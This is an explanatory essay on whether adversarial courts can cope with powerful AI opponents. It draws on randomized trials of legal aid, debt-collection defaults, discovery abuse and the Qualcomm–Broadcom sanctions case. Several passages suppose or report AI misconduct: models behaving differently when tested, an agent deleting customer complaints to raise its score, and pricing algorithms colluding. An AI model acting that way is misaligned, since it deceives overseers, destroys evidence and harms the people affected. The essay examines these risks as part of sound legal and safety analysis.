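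Oversight can work even when the overseers know less than the agent. Legislators know less about monetary policy than central bankers do, but with the help of staff economists they can see whether inflation is on target, question the bankers about it and eventually replace them. Rost stresses that these checks are independent. A bank that explains itself badly may still have to answer to a committee. But if the agent is so capable that the overseers cannot judge its performance at all, the checks fail together, because they all rely on that judgment.

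The safeguards in a court could all fail on the same evidence. Suppose cross-examination, the trial judge and the appeals court each miss half of all misleading expert reports. If their mistakes are independent, one misleading report in eight gets past all three. If all three miss the same reports, because nobody involved can follow the analysis, half get through. The appeals court is especially likely to repeat the trial court's mistakes, because it hears no new evidence.

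Rost distinguishes two reasons why a decider might not understand a system. Its workings may be opaque, because somebody hides them or nobody has the tools to inspect them, or they may be incomprehensible, so that a human could not follow them even with full access. Courts have struggled even with opacity, the milder problem. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider risk scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, although its developer kept the method secret. The court required written warnings about the program's limits. COMPAS was a simple statistical tool, and other researchers found that it predicted no better than untrained volunteers. If secrecy alone could make a court settle for warnings, courts should worry more about a system that nobody can explain.

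No one knows whether any AI system will be incomprehensible in this sense. Rost concedes that if the problem is only opacity, better tools for inspecting AI might solve it. The argument also assumes a single superintelligent agent, and Rost allows that several agents with different goals could check one another. An adversarial process is one way to arrange that, provided the opposing party is capable enough.

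### Harm before a case begins

The manufacturer has 21 days to answer a complaint, and the bakery may need months to discover what went wrong before it can file one. These delays are tolerable when the harm is a burned oven and money can make up for it. Software can do a great deal in that time. Hadfield and Koh cite the Flash Crash of 2010, which wiped about $1 trillion off share prices in 15 minutes. Automated trading probably made the crash worse, and no court could have intervened that quickly. Prices recovered most of the loss the same day, so the crash is better evidence of speed than of lasting damage.

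Other harms may never lead to a case because nobody notices them. Kolt worries about very large numbers of AI agents making rapid small decisions that are individually harmless but destructive together. Suppose software agents add ten cents to each of two million bills. They take as much as the bakery lost in the fire, but no customer has a reason to hire a lawyer. When small losses are spread over many people, American law lets one plaintiff sue for all of them in a class action, but somebody still has to spot the pattern. Kolt also expects that a superintelligent agent under test might avoid open violations of the law while committing hidden ones. This is still a prediction, but current models can often detect when researchers are testing them and behave differently when they do.

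A victim who does notice may have nobody to sue. A plaintiff needs a name and address to serve the complaint, which is why American states make companies register and name someone to receive legal papers. Hadfield points out that AI agents have no such registry. The obvious defendant is the person who sent the agent out, but the people it deals with may be unable to identify that person. This was a minor problem with the agents of mid-2025, which needed a user to enter a name and card details for each purchase. It becomes serious if agents trade for days on their own. Hadfield would require every agent to register and would penalize businesses that deal with unregistered ones. An official could then stop a dangerous agent by suspending its registration, without waiting for a lawsuit.

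Damages that come too late for one victim may still protect the next by deterring the wrongdoer. Courts routinely rely on deterrence, and it is the best answer to the complaint that they are slow. But deterrence requires someone who fears the penalty and can prevent the harm, and an AI agent may not fear it. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026), an article on the law of agency, quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey's remark that robots do not necessarily care about money. Many failures also come from incompetence, and a threat does not help an agent that does not know it is making a mistake.

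That leaves the owner, who does care about money. But Hadfield and Koh observe that few legal rules hold people liable for events they could neither foresee nor control. An owner who told an agent to make $1 million may have foreseen very little of what it did. Lawmakers could make owners liable anyway, which would at least give owners a reason to supervise their agents.

Kolt expects that supervising agents that work at superhuman speed and scale will be expensive, and having a human check every step would cancel most of the benefit of using them. Owners could use other AI systems to monitor their agents. Kolt considers this promising but risky, because the monitors can fail in the same ways as the agents. Even a perfect monitor would only detect problems, and someone would still have to act on them.

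### Two replies

People who trust existing institutions can answer that a court sets its own pace for everyone. A lawyer with the fastest software still gets about 15 minutes before a federal appeals court, and the judge decides how many pages each side may file and how many witnesses it may question. In the contest model, a limit tight enough to hold both sides to the same effort restores the bakery's chance to 75 percent, whatever the manufacturer's hours cost. Such limits are probably the most effective tool courts have against an opponent whose advantage is volume. They are less useful against an advantage in quality, because a page limit does not stop the manufacturer from having software test a thousand drafts of the same 25 pages. Delay also favors the party holding the money. And a court's timetable applies only once there is a case, so this reply does not address harm that happens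 before then.

Their other reply is that the weaker side can buy the same tools. In the contest model, only the ratio of the two sides' costs matters, so if AI cuts both to a tenth, the bakery is back at 75 percent, though the judge has ten times as much to read. But cheaper legal work will not reveal a thermostat test that the bakery has never heard of. The tool must also keep serving its user's interests. Hadfield and Koh report that independent pricing algorithms that met repeatedly in experiments learned to keep prices above the competitive level, with some evidence of the same among German gas stations. AI systems that faced each other in thousands of lawsuits might also learn to oppose each other less forcefully, but applying the pricing results to litigation is conjecture.

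Galanter would have wanted more than better tools, because he thought the most promising remedy was to organize one-shotters into groups that could act as repeat players. Forty bakeries with the same oven could share an expert and compare their records, which might make the pattern of failures obvious. Both sides of the dispute also cite corporations and governments as precedent. Kolt raises this precedent as an objection to his own worries, then calls the law's record with corporations and governments "mixed".

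### The points in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about how courts behave. The contest model is alarming only if relative effort strongly influences who wins. The most direct test is cases in which one side has no lawyer or far less money. A strategic party can also gain by raising its opponent's costs, which in the model does the same damage as lowering its own. How far discovery allows this is a separate factual question.

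The two camps also differ on how well courts handle outright dishonesty. An opponent with cheap labor is much more dangerous if the rules of evidence let fabricated evidence through and courts rarely impose sanctions. Rost's fear that checks fail together has a human counterpart in wrongful convictions, where we can ask how many errors got past a defense lawyer, a jury and an appeal.

People also disagree about whether the law can respond quickly enough. Optimists expect it to adapt when somebody finds a new way to exploit it, but that can take a long time, as it did with patent assertion entities, firms that earn money by demanding payment on patents they do not use to make products. Optimists also expect outsiders with money at stake to expose what courts and regulators miss, as short sellers sometimes do. With AI, people disagree about whether courts can keep up with cheap filings and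 fast-acting agents, and whether a weaker party is still at a disadvantage when it has the same AI as its opponent.

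## What happens in court when one side has no lawyer or far less money

People who hire lawyers may have more money or stronger cases than people who go to court alone, and lawyers often turn weak cases away. So if tenants with lawyers keep their homes more often, the lawyers may have helped them, or may have picked tenants who would have won anyway. Researchers can separate these explanations by offering lawyers at random to people who all want one. Those who get an offer and those who don't should then have equally strong cases on average, so a large difference in results must come from the offer. Few researchers have done this. Greiner and Pattanayak (2012), in *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, reviewed dozens of studies of legal representation and found only two whose numbers they trusted, both randomized.

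### Tenants in Manhattan

Seron, Van Ryzin and colleagues (2001), in *The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants*, ran one of those two trials in New York City's Housing Court. According to a 1993 estimate they cite, 98 percent of landlords there had lawyers, compared with 12 percent of tenants. At the Manhattan courthouse, a paralegal approached tenants who were waiting in line to respond to suits for unpaid rent. If a tenant was poor enough for legal aid and wanted a lawyer, an attorney reviewed the case and then opened a numbered envelope containing the tenant's group assignment. This process assigned 134 tenants to a program that recruited volunteer lawyers. Another 134 returned to their places in line. The same three judges heard cases from both groups and did not know which cases were in the study.

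The court entered judgment against 52 percent of the tenants who went back to the line and 32 percent of those in the program. Since the two groups had equally good cases on average, the envelope determined the outcome for about one tenant in five. The program's cases took 111 days on average, compared with 82 for the others. But only 13 percent led to further motions after judgment, for example to delay an eviction or undo a harsh settlement, compared with 29 percent of the others.

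Staff initially marked some tenants in the program for only advice or a paralegal's help, and in the end 56 percent of the program group had a lawyer, compared with 4 percent of the other group. If the program helped only by supplying lawyers, dividing the 20-point difference in judgments by this 52-point difference in representation puts the effect of having a lawyer at about 38 points. Seron and colleagues give a smaller estimate of 29 points, with judgments against 22 percent of represented tenants and 51 percent of the rest. The 20-point figure is the safest because it relies only on the lottery.

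Some of the benefit came from getting tenants to court. About 28 percent of the tenants outside the program defaulted or failed to appear, compared with 16 percent of those in it. If every tenant who stayed away lost, this difference could account for as much as 12 of the 20 points. The rest of the lawyers' work was fairly routine. Legal aid staff told the researchers that the lawyers worked out how much rent the tenant really owed, pressed the welfare agency to pay its share and got reductions where the landlord had neglected repairs.

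The trial may understate how much lawyers can help. The court's administrator had chosen judges known for helping people without lawyers, and most of the volunteer lawyers came from corporate firms and had never handled an eviction. But the program looked for cases in which a lawyer seemed likely to help, so the average tenant might gain less from having one.

### Unemployment hearings in Boston

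Greiner and Pattanayak's own trial found a much smaller effect. The Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, a student-run clinic with faculty supervision, represents people in disputes over unemployment benefits. From 2008 to 2010, the researchers randomly chose which callers to offer help. The 78 claimants with an offer won 76 percent of the time, and the 129 without one won 72 percent. By the researchers' preferred estimate, an offer's true effect on the win rate was probably between a loss of 6 percentage points and a gain of 9. A modest benefit is possible, but a gain as large as the one in Manhattan is very unlikely.

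The offer slowed the cases down. They took about 53 days from the clinic's first interview to a decision, compared with 37 days for cases without an offer, mainly because the students needed time to prepare. About a third of the clinic's clients had wrongly lost at the first stage and would eventually win. The offer probably made them wait longer for money they needed.

About 39 percent of claimants without an offer probably found help elsewhere, while more than 90 percent of those with an offer had a representative. That gap of just over 50 points is almost the same as in Manhattan, so outside help cannot explain why the Manhattan trial found a large effect and this one did not. Outside help does make the effect of actually using a representative hard to measure. Greiner and Pattanayak suspect that claimants who found other help were unusually persistent, and persistence may also win hearings.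 Their estimate of the effect of using a representative runs from a loss of 14 points to a gain of 23, which is too wide to be useful.

The callers may have needed less help than most claimants. Among claimants who had lost at the first stage and appealed, callers without an offer from the clinic won 65 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for all such claimants in Massachusetts. People who find and call the clinic may also be good at explaining a case to a judge.

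The procedure was also very different from an ordinary lawsuit, mixing adversarial and inquisitorial methods. Before the hearing, an official of the benefits agency collected documents from both sides. The judge questioned each witness first, the rule against hearsay (secondhand testimony) did not apply, and the question to be decided was usually simple, such as whether the employer had fired the claimant for missing work. Manhattan's judges were also willing to help people without lawyers, yet the gap there was large. Having an official gather the file may matter more than the judge's willingness to help, but the two trials differ in too many ways to prove it.

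### Full and limited help in Massachusetts evictions

Greiner, Pattanayak and Jonathan Hennessy also ran two trials with tenants in Massachusetts. *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (2013) reports the first, set in a District Court, where help with paperwork was a poor substitute for a lawyer. Nearly all 129 households got a legal aid lawyer's help in preparing an answer and discovery requests, and a lottery decided which would also be offered a lawyer for the whole case. About two-thirds of the households with that offer kept their homes, compared with about one-third of the rest. The households with the offer also received payments or forgiven rent worth about nine months' rent on average, compared with two months' for the others.

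The other trial took place in a specialist Housing Court. Some tenants got an offer of full representation, and the rest got a referral to a lawyer-for-the-day program, in which a lawyer at the courthouse helps people with that day's hearing. *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2012) compared who kept the home, how much money changed hands and how much work each case made for the court. Tenants with the offer were no more likely to keep the right to stay than tenants with the referral. The trial had no group without help, so it doesn't show whether tenants would have done as well without any lawyer.

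J-PAL's research summary, *Legal Representation and Housing Court Cases in the United States*, suggests that the lawyer-for-the-day program may have been unusually good. It also notes that a housing specialist led the mediation sessions forcefully and that judges encouraged settlement, which may have left lawyers little room to change the result. In slides comparing the trials, Greiner and colleagues describe the District Court lawyers' style as "aggressive, confrontational, scary" and the Housing Court lawyers' style as "facilitative, deal-brokering". The District Court program also sought out and screened clients, while the Housing Court program waited for tenants to come to it. Any of these differences could explain the results, and the trials were too small to separate their effects.

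### What lawyers add

The sociologist Rebecca Sandefur combined the available studies of civil cases in "Elements of Professional Expertise" (2015). She distinguished knowledge of law and procedure from relational expertise, which is skill in dealing with the people who run a court. Lawyers made the most difference where they guided clients through procedures that are fairly simple for a lawyer and where their presence led courts to follow their own rules. Most of the studies were not randomized. Sandefur used statistical bounds to allow for this, but her results are still less certain than those of the lotteries. Her findings are consistent with what the Manhattan lawyers did, which was mostly routine work that a layperson would not know how to do.

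If Sandefur is right, a weaker party often needs basic competence more than brilliance, and AI could supply some of that competence cheaply. Software can tell a tenant which form to file, for example. But clerks and judges also seem to take more care when a lawyer is present, and nobody has shown that they do so when a tenant has consulted software.

The statistics show the largest gap in immigration courts. The government always sends a lawyer to argue for deportation, but the immigrant has no right to a free one. Ingrid Eagly and Steven Shafer's "A National Study of Access to Counsel in Immigration Court" (2015) covered more than 1.2 million cases decided between 2007 and 2012. Only 37 percent of the immigrants had a lawyer, and only 14 percent of those in detention did. In similar cases, immigrants with a lawyer had about five and a half times the odds of winning the right to stay.

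That figure probably exaggerates what the lawyers achieved. An immigrant with no legal ground to stay has little reason to pay a lawyer, and charities that offer free lawyers look for cases they can win. Eagly and Shafer controlled for differences such as nationality and detention, but they could not tell from court records how strong a person's claim was before a lawyer took it. They also found that the odds of asking for relief were 15 times higher for immigrants with a lawyer. Selection explains some of that gap too, but the gap suggests that many people without lawyers never learn that relief is available to them.

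New York City's Universal Access to Counsel program has since tested legal help for tenants on a much larger scale than the 1990s lottery. It offers a free lawyer in Housing Court to tenants with incomes up to twice the federal poverty line. Cassidy and Currie, in *The Effects of Legal Representation on Tenant Outcomes in Housing Court*, used the program's gradual introduction and court data from 2016 to 2019 to estimate its effects. Tenants who gained lawyers were less likely to face an order giving the landlord possession or a warrant for their eviction, and the court ordered them to pay less. This evidence is weaker than a lottery's, but it agrees with the earlier results and comes from an ordinary public program.

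*Equilibrium Effects of Eviction Protections* (Collinson, Humphries and colleagues, 2024) found that landlords also responded to the program, raising advertised rents by $22 to $38 a month within two years of its arrival. A lottery among a few hundred tenants is too small to change the market, so it cannot detect this effect. A lawyer may therefore protect a tenant in court while other tenants pay part of the cost through higher rents.

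### Lawsuits that nobody answers

In most American debt-collection cases, only one side takes part. *How Debt Collectors Are Transforming the Business of State Courts*, a 2020 report by the Pew Charitable Trusts, found that courts had decided more than 70 percent of these suits by default judgment over the previous decade. Nearly all the companies suing had lawyers, but fewer than 10 percent of the people they sued did. These figures come from the places that kept records, and only Texas had comprehensive statewide data.

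Such cases are a large part of civil courts' work. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* that debt suits rose from 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013. If 70 percent of those ended in default, creditors won about 2.8 million cases that year without opposition. By 2019, debt suits made up 37 percent of civil cases in Michigan's district courts.

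Almost none of the safeguards in the bakery's lawsuit operate in a case like this. The company suing may have bought the debt from another firm and received little more than a name and an amount. If nobody asks for the original contract, the company may never have to produce it. Nobody cross-examines its witness or points out when a debt is too old to collect. Many defendants do owe the money, but Curl and colleagues write that many of the suits have no merit and that answering one is not complicated.

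Some people never learn that a company has sued them. In 2009 New York's attorney general sued to overturn about 100,000 default judgments, alleging that a delivery company had falsely claimed to have handed defendants their papers. Others receive the papers but do not understand them. New York lets defendants answer by ticking boxes on a form, but one box asks whether they want to invoke "laches", the defense that a plaintiff waited unreasonably long to sue. Upsolve, a nonprofit, trained volunteers to explain the form and asked a federal court to protect them from New York's ban on practicing law without a license. It won an injunction, which an appeals court later overturned.

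Kapoor and Narayanan generally expect existing institutions to cope with AI, but even they consider this part of the system already broken. A strategic party needs no special skill to win cases that nobody answers. It only has to file many of them, and AI makes that cheaper. New York has since adopted one of the more promising remedies. The court's clerk now mails a separate notice to each person sued over a consumer debt, and the court may not enter a default judgment if the notice comes back undelivered. This protects people who never received the papers, but it does little for someone who reads the notice and ignores it.

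### Strong litigants and strong cases

Galanter's essay on repeat players led other researchers to count how often different kinds of litigants win. "Do the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead?" (Wheeler et al., 1987) examined nearly 6,000 decisions by 16 state supreme courts from 1870 to 1970. The party that looked stronger, such as a company facing an individual, had an advantage of only about 5 percentage points. Donald Songer and Reginald Sheehan (1992) found a much larger advantage in the federal appeals courts, especially for the federal government. Stacia Haynie (1994) found that weaker parties did better than stronger ones before the Philippine Supreme Court.

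These counts cannot show whether money wins cases, and the 5-point figure does not estimate how much wealth helps in court, because the parties' choices determine which disputes a court decides. Suppose 50 bakeries sue an oven manufacturer, and 20 of them deserve to win. The manufacturer knows its own products, so it can recognize the strong cases, and it settles 15 of them. A court that decides the other 35 cases perfectly will rule for the manufacturer in 30, or 86 percent, even though money has not caused any wrong decisions. The counts can also understate the manufacturer's advantage. If its lawyers scare bakeries with good cases out of suing, those cases are never counted.

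Philadelphia provided a better test in murder cases, where both sides always have lawyers. The city assigned about one in five poor defendants to its public defender's office, which had salaried lawyers and investigators. The others got court-appointed private lawyers, who were paid low flat fees. The assignment was effectively random, so the two groups should have had equally strong cases. James Anderson and Paul Heaton (2012), in "How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?", found that the public defenders' clients were 19 percent less likely to be convicted of murder and 62 percent less likely to get a life sentence. Outcomes clearly depended on which kind of lawyer a defendant had, even though all the lawyers were licensed. The difference probably reflects pay and support as well as skill, and a similar gap between lawyers might matter less in a minor civil case.

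### How large a gap the process tolerates

The lotteries also roughly show how strongly relative effort affects who wins. In the contest model, the odds of winning equal the merit weight times the ratio of the two sides' hours. A lottery leaves the merits unchanged on average, so a change in the odds shows how much effective effort the offer added.

| Trial | Success without the offer | Success with the offer | Increase in the odds |
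|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan tenants avoiding judgment | 48% | 68% | 2.3 times |
| Massachusetts District Court tenants keeping their homes | About 33% | About 67% | About 4 times |
| Boston unemployment claimants winning | 72% | 76% | 1.2 times, possibly none |

In the two eviction trials, offering tenants a lawyer had the same effect as doubling or quadrupling their effort. This suggests that courts where each side has to build its own case do not cope very well with even the ordinary gap between a lawyer and a layperson. The unemployment hearings seem to have coped much better. The eviction figures reflect more than the effect of better argument, because some tenants gained simply by turning up, and the District Court tenants who were not offered a lawyer already had help with their papers.

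None of these trials tested a gap close to the tenfold cost advantage in the earlier example of the bakery and the manufacturer. They helped the weaker side and left the stronger side unchanged. If a gap between two humans can change the result for one tenant in five, there is little reason to expect the same courts to cope with a much larger gap between a person and an opponent with advanced AI. The evidence for that larger gap is still indirect, and most of it comes from short, simple cases involving poor people.

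The most promising safeguards are an official who gathers the documents, a judge who asks the first questions, a lawyer available at the courthouse and a court that checks whether the defendant knows about the suit. They reduce how much a person must do alone, so they should also help against an opponent with AI. But they work best when the facts are easy to find. An unemployment judge can usually learn in an hour why somebody lost a job. To learn why an oven caught fire, she would need an expert and the manufacturer's test records. If the manufacturer's software agent had deleted the complaints about thermostats, she would receive the same incomplete file as the bakery.

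## Discovery and document floods as ways to impose costs

Discovery is supposed to get the bakery the manufacturer's test reports, but it also lets each side make the other spend money. Curl and colleagues trace the problem to two features of the procedure. The party that holds the documents knows what is in them and wants to hand over as little useful material as it can. It must also search its own files for its opponent, at its own expense.

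### Demanding too much, producing too much and hiding the rest

Suppose the bakery asks for "all documents concerning thermostats" over ten years. The request takes a few minutes to write, but to answer it the manufacturer has to work out which employees might have relevant files, collect their email and remove the duplicates. Lawyers then read what is left and decide whether each document answers the request and whether it is privileged, meaning a confidential exchange with a lawyer that the manufacturer may withhold. If the bakery adds a line to cover another department, the manufacturer may need another month to read the additional documents.

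A judge can't easily tell whether such a request is abusive. The bakery has never seen the files, so it may ask for too much because it does not know where the test report is. In "Discovery as Abuse" (1989), the federal judge Frank Easterbrook argued that judges know less about a case than either party, so they cannot tell a request meant to find evidence from one meant to run up the other side's costs.

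The manufacturer can answer with a document flood, reading the request as broadly as possible and sending two million pages shortly before the depositions begin. The bad test report is somewhere among duplicate drafts and delivery schedules, so the bakery's lawyers must read everything or risk missing it. Lawyers used cruder methods before documents were electronic. Curl and colleagues repeat Charles Yablon's story of a firm that printed its documents on dark red, foul-smelling paper, which made them almost illegible and made opposing lawyers feel sick.

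The manufacturer can instead read the request narrowly. It might search for "thermostat" when its engineers write "control unit", or skip the laptop of the engineer who ran the test. It has a strong motive to keep the report hidden, because the report could make it lose this case and forty others, and only its own employees have seen it. The bakery can't object as it could to a flood, because it doesn't know the report exists.

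### What the costs do to a settlement

Most cases settle, so the main effect of these costs is on the price. Let J be the judgment the plaintiff would win and p the chance of winning it. Let Cp and Cd be what the plaintiff and the defendant would each still have to spend to get to a judgment, with each side paying its own lawyers. Carrying on is worth pJ − Cp to the plaintiff, who should refuse any offer below that. Carrying on costs the defendant pJ + Cd on average, so the defendant should be willing to pay anything up to that. A settlement S that suits both must lie between the two:

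pJ − Cp ≤ S ≤ pJ + Cd

Suppose a plaintiff has a 10 percent chance of winning $500,000, so the expected judgment is $50,000. The plaintiff has few documents and would spend $20,000 on litigation, while the defendant would spend $400,000, mostly on searching its own files. The plaintiff would then settle for as little as $30,000, and the defendant would pay as much as $450,000. If they split the difference, the defendant pays $240,000, nearly five times the expected judgment.

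The midpoint of the range is pJ + (Cd − Cp)/2, so every extra dollar of cost that one side can force on the other moves the midpoint by 50 cents. This works just as well for defendants. Say the bakery has a 75 percent chance of winning $200,000, and each side expects to spend $20,000. The midpoint is $150,000, the same as the expected judgment. If the manufacturer sends a flood of documents that would cost the bakery another $100,000 to read, the midpoint drops to $100,000. If the documents would cost $140,000 to read, the bakery would do better to abandon a good case than to continue. It could save money by reading only some of the pages, but that would lower its chance of winning.

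The formula also shows limits to this pressure. Because it counts only future costs, the midpoint falls from $240,000 to $90,000 once the first defendant has spent $300,000 of its $400,000, so a plaintiff with a weak case needs to settle early. The threat to litigate must also be believable. A plaintiff with a 3 percent chance of winning $500,000 would spend $20,000 to gain an expected $15,000, and a defendant who knows this can refuse to pay. A company that faces many such claims may refuse even when paying would be cheaper, to discourage the next plaintiff. The parties also don't have to settle at the midpoint.

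### Is this common, or a problem of large cases?

The best evidence on ordinary cases is the *National, Case-Based Civil Rules Survey* (Lee and Willging, 2009) from the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts. It surveyed lawyers about specific federal cases that had ended in late 2008, and nearly half of those invited replied. In cases with any discovery, the median cost of the whole case, including lawyers' fees, was $15,000 for plaintiffs and $20,000 for defendants. Discovery made up 20 percent of that cost for plaintiffs and 27 percent for defendants. The $5,000 difference between the median costs would move the midpoint of the settlement range by only $2,500, in cases where the median stakes were $160,000 or more.

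More than half of the lawyers said discovery had cost the right amount for what was at stake, although 27 percent of defense lawyers thought it had cost too much. About half said the cost of discovery had no effect on the chance of settlement, and roughly three in ten said it made settlement more likely. Only 2 or 3 percent said the case would not have settled without that cost.

After inflation, the median defendant's costs had barely changed since a similar survey in 1997, but costs at the 95th percentile had risen by half, to $300,000. Among defendants who both requested and produced electronic documents, costs at the 95th percentile were almost $1 million.

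Large companies report still higher figures. The *Litigation Cost Survey of Major Companies* (2010) went to the 200 largest companies in the United States and covers the years to 2008. Its sponsors were the U.S. Chamber Institute for Legal Reform and two other groups with corporate members, Lawyers for Civil Justice and the Civil Justice Reform Group. All three wanted narrower discovery rules, and they presented the results to the committee that writes those rules. The invitation to companies said the data would help "lay a foundation for change". Only 37 companies replied, and only 20 could say what discovery had cost in their major cases (those with more than $250,000 in outside costs) that closed in 2008. The average was about $620,000 a case. Against an individual with few documents, a bill of that size would move the midpoint by around $300,000.

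The survey's most quoted finding is that in major cases that went to trial in 2008, companies produced an average of nearly five million pages, of which fewer than 5,000 became exhibits. The other pages may still have been useful, because lawyers also use documents to prepare for depositions, value a claim or rule out a theory. The ratio of about 1,000 to 1 also does not show who was to blame, since overbroad requests and deliberate floods both raise it. The survey also found that outside legal costs rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Curl and colleagues describe this as the cost of large cases, but the figures cover all of the companies' litigation.

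Lawyers give gloomier answers about discovery when asked about the system than when asked about a case they have just finished. In a survey by the American Bar Association's Section of Litigation, 51 percent said that discovery is commonly abused, and 83 percent said that costs force parties to settle cases that should not settle on their merits. Their median estimate of discovery's share of costs in cases that never reach trial was 70 percent, far above what the lawyers in Lee and Willging's study reported. Some of them may handle bigger cases, but a general question also encourages people to recall their worst case, so answers about particular cases are a better guide to what is typical.

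Heavy cost pressure therefore seems to be mainly a problem in large cases, especially when one side holds nearly all the documents. This evidence is old. The Duke Law-Bolch Judicial Institute's *National Case-Based Survey of Counsel* repeated many of the same questions in 2019, but it got only 91 replies and warned against drawing conclusions from them. The surveys are also weak evidence about concealment, because a lawyer whose opponent has hidden something well will report that discovery went fine. In Lee and Willging's survey, 36 percent of plaintiffs' lawyers said that discovery had produced too little information, compared with 22 percent of defense lawyers, and some of them may have been right to be suspicious.

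### How Broadcom found the emails

Qualcomm, a maker of mobile phone chips, sued its rival Broadcom in 2005 for infringing two patents by selling products that used H.264, a standard for compressing video. Companies that helped the Joint Video Team write the standard had to disclose any patents it might need and license them free or on reasonable terms. If Qualcomm had taken part in 2002 or early 2003, while the team was writing the standard, it could not sue companies for using H.264. Broadcom asked for all documents about Qualcomm's involvement. Qualcomm agreed to produce whatever a reasonable search turned up, and said it had first attended a meeting in December 2003, after the team had published the standard.

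Two employees whom Qualcomm had chosen as the most knowledgeable about the subject gave false testimony to the same effect. Nobody had searched their computers. Broadcom's only evidence against them was a mailing list from December 2002 that included the address of a Qualcomm engineer, Viji Raveendran. Qualcomm said the list proved nothing.

The trial began in January 2007. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendant's Motion for Sanctions* (2008), a young lawyer preparing Raveendran to testify found an email welcoming her to the list. A search of her laptop turned up 21 more emails from 2002. Qualcomm's trial team decided not to hand them over. Four days later, one of its lawyers told the judge there was no evidence that any email had gone to the list. When Raveendran testified, another Qualcomm lawyer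 asked her only whether she remembered reading such emails. Broadcom's lawyer then asked whether she had received any, and she admitted that she had.

During discovery in their patent case, Qualcomm gave Broadcom 1.2 million pages of marginal relevance while concealing documents that it should have produced. It produced 21 of the missing emails over lunch during the trial, and the jury found for Broadcom two days later. Qualcomm then insisted for more than two months that its search had been reasonable. When it finally searched the email of 21 employees, it found more than 46,000 documents that it should have produced. The trial judge ordered Qualcomm to pay Broadcom's legal costs and held that it could not enforce the patents against anyone. In *Qualcomm v. Broadcom* (2008), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, upheld the findings of misconduct but limited the ban to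 products that use the H.264 video standard.

This was in a way a success for cross-examination, but the question worked only because Broadcom had obtained the mailing list and could afford to take a patent case to trial. If Broadcom had settled in December 2006, as most defendants would have done by then, the emails on the laptop would have stayed undisclosed.

As the district court pointed out, the rules also left Qualcomm's lawyers in a better legal position for hiding the documents than for openly refusing to produce them. Normally, when one side refuses to produce documents, the other asks the judge to compel production, and the judge can then make the refusing side's lawyers pay. Broadcom had no reason to ask, since Qualcomm had promised to produce everything.

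The judge who handled the discovery dispute at first sanctioned six of those lawyers. Two months later the trial judge set the penalties aside, because Qualcomm's privilege had kept the lawyers from defending themselves, and sent the matter back. After a new hearing, the court declined to penalize any of them in its *Order Declining to Impose Sanctions Against the Responding Attorneys* (2010). By then the lawyers had spent some fifteen months gathering evidence for their defense, and Qualcomm's outside counsel had reviewed 1.6 million documents. The lawyers had searched badly and missed several warnings, but they had also asked repeatedly whether the company had taken part. Fifteen Qualcomm employees had wrongly told them, on 31 occasions, that it had not or probably had not. The oven manufacturer's lawyer could be misinformed in the same way when asking about thermostat complaints that a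 software agent has already deleted.

### Rules against both abuses

Since 2015, Federal Rule 26 has limited discovery to what is proportional to the needs of the case. The judge weighs factors such as the amount in dispute, each side's resources and access to the information, and whether the likely benefit justifies the expense. This is a reasonable defense against excessive demands, but the manufacturer supplies most of the evidence about how burdensome a search would be, and neither the judge nor the bakery can easily check it.

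Rule 34 addresses document floods by requiring a party to produce documents as it ordinarily keeps them or to sort and label them to match the requests. The manufacturer therefore may not shuffle its files before sending them, but it may still send a great many, and an outsider can find files confusing even in their ordinary order. A party that objects to a request must also say whether it is withholding anything because of that objection. Qualcomm's answer, however, promised to produce documents rather than objecting.

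A judge can also shift some of the cost to the party that made the request. That would stop the plaintiff with the 10 percent claim, who would not pay $400,000 to pursue $50,000. Judges rarely do this. In the Fortune 200 survey, companies recalled one instance in 743 disputes over electronic documents. The survey's sponsors wanted requesting parties to pay routinely, which would also stop many good claims. If the bakery had to pay $150,000 to search the manufacturer's files, it would lose money on average by suing, even with a 75 percent chance of winning $200,000.

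Rule 37(e) covers electronic data that a party should have preserved for a lawsuit but lost because it did not take reasonable steps to keep it. If the data cannot be replaced, the judge may order whatever is needed to make up for the harm. The most severe penalties, such as telling jurors to assume that the data was unfavorable or entering a default judgment, require proof that the party meant to deprive its opponent of the data. That requirement suits a manager who wipes a server, but it fits the thermostat complaints poorly, because nobody at the manufacturer wanted them gone. The agent deleted them to improve its score, perhaps before anyone expected a lawsuit. The manufacturer would probably escape the worst penalties unless courts attribute an agent's purposes to its owner.

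Finally, under Rule 53 the judge can appoint a special master, usually an experienced lawyer or a retired judge, to supervise discovery. A master with access to the manufacturer's systems can choose the search terms and see whose laptops nobody has searched. This adds some of the strengths of an inquisitorial process and is probably the best of these measures for preventing concealment. But the parties generally have to pay for the master, and a judge will seldom appoint one until somebody has reason to suspect that something is missing.

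### Software that reads the documents

Most of the expense of producing documents comes from reading them. Nicholas Pace and Laura Zakaras of RAND, a nonprofit research institute, collected figures from 57 cases at eight very large companies for *Where the Money Goes* (2012). Lawyers' review typically accounted for 73 percent of the cost of producing electronic documents, and collecting the files for 8 percent. The companies were volunteers and not a representative sample, but the result is unsurprising because review is slow. Even at 100 documents an hour, the fastest rate anyone claimed, a lawyer has 36 seconds for each document and would need 10,000 hours, or about five years of working time, to read a million.

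Human readers are also not very reliable. Pace and Zakaras describe a test in which seven teams of lawyers with the same training and instructions reviewed the same 28,000 documents, which the organizers had sorted into 12,000 groups. One team judged 23 percent of the groups relevant, and another 54 percent.

Machine-assisted review began with predictive coding. Lawyers mark a sample of documents as relevant or not, and the software learns from the sample and scores the rest for relevance. The lawyers repeatedly correct some of its choices, and the software adjusts, until the two mostly agree. People then read only the documents that score above a chosen threshold. The few studies available to RAND suggested that the software found at least as many relevant documents as human readers did. One estimated that it would have saved about 80 percent of lawyers' hours, but that study came from Equivio,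 which sold such software, and left out the software's price. Pace and Zakaras found no publicized case that had used the method by the end of 2011. A federal judge in New York approved it in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* a few months later.

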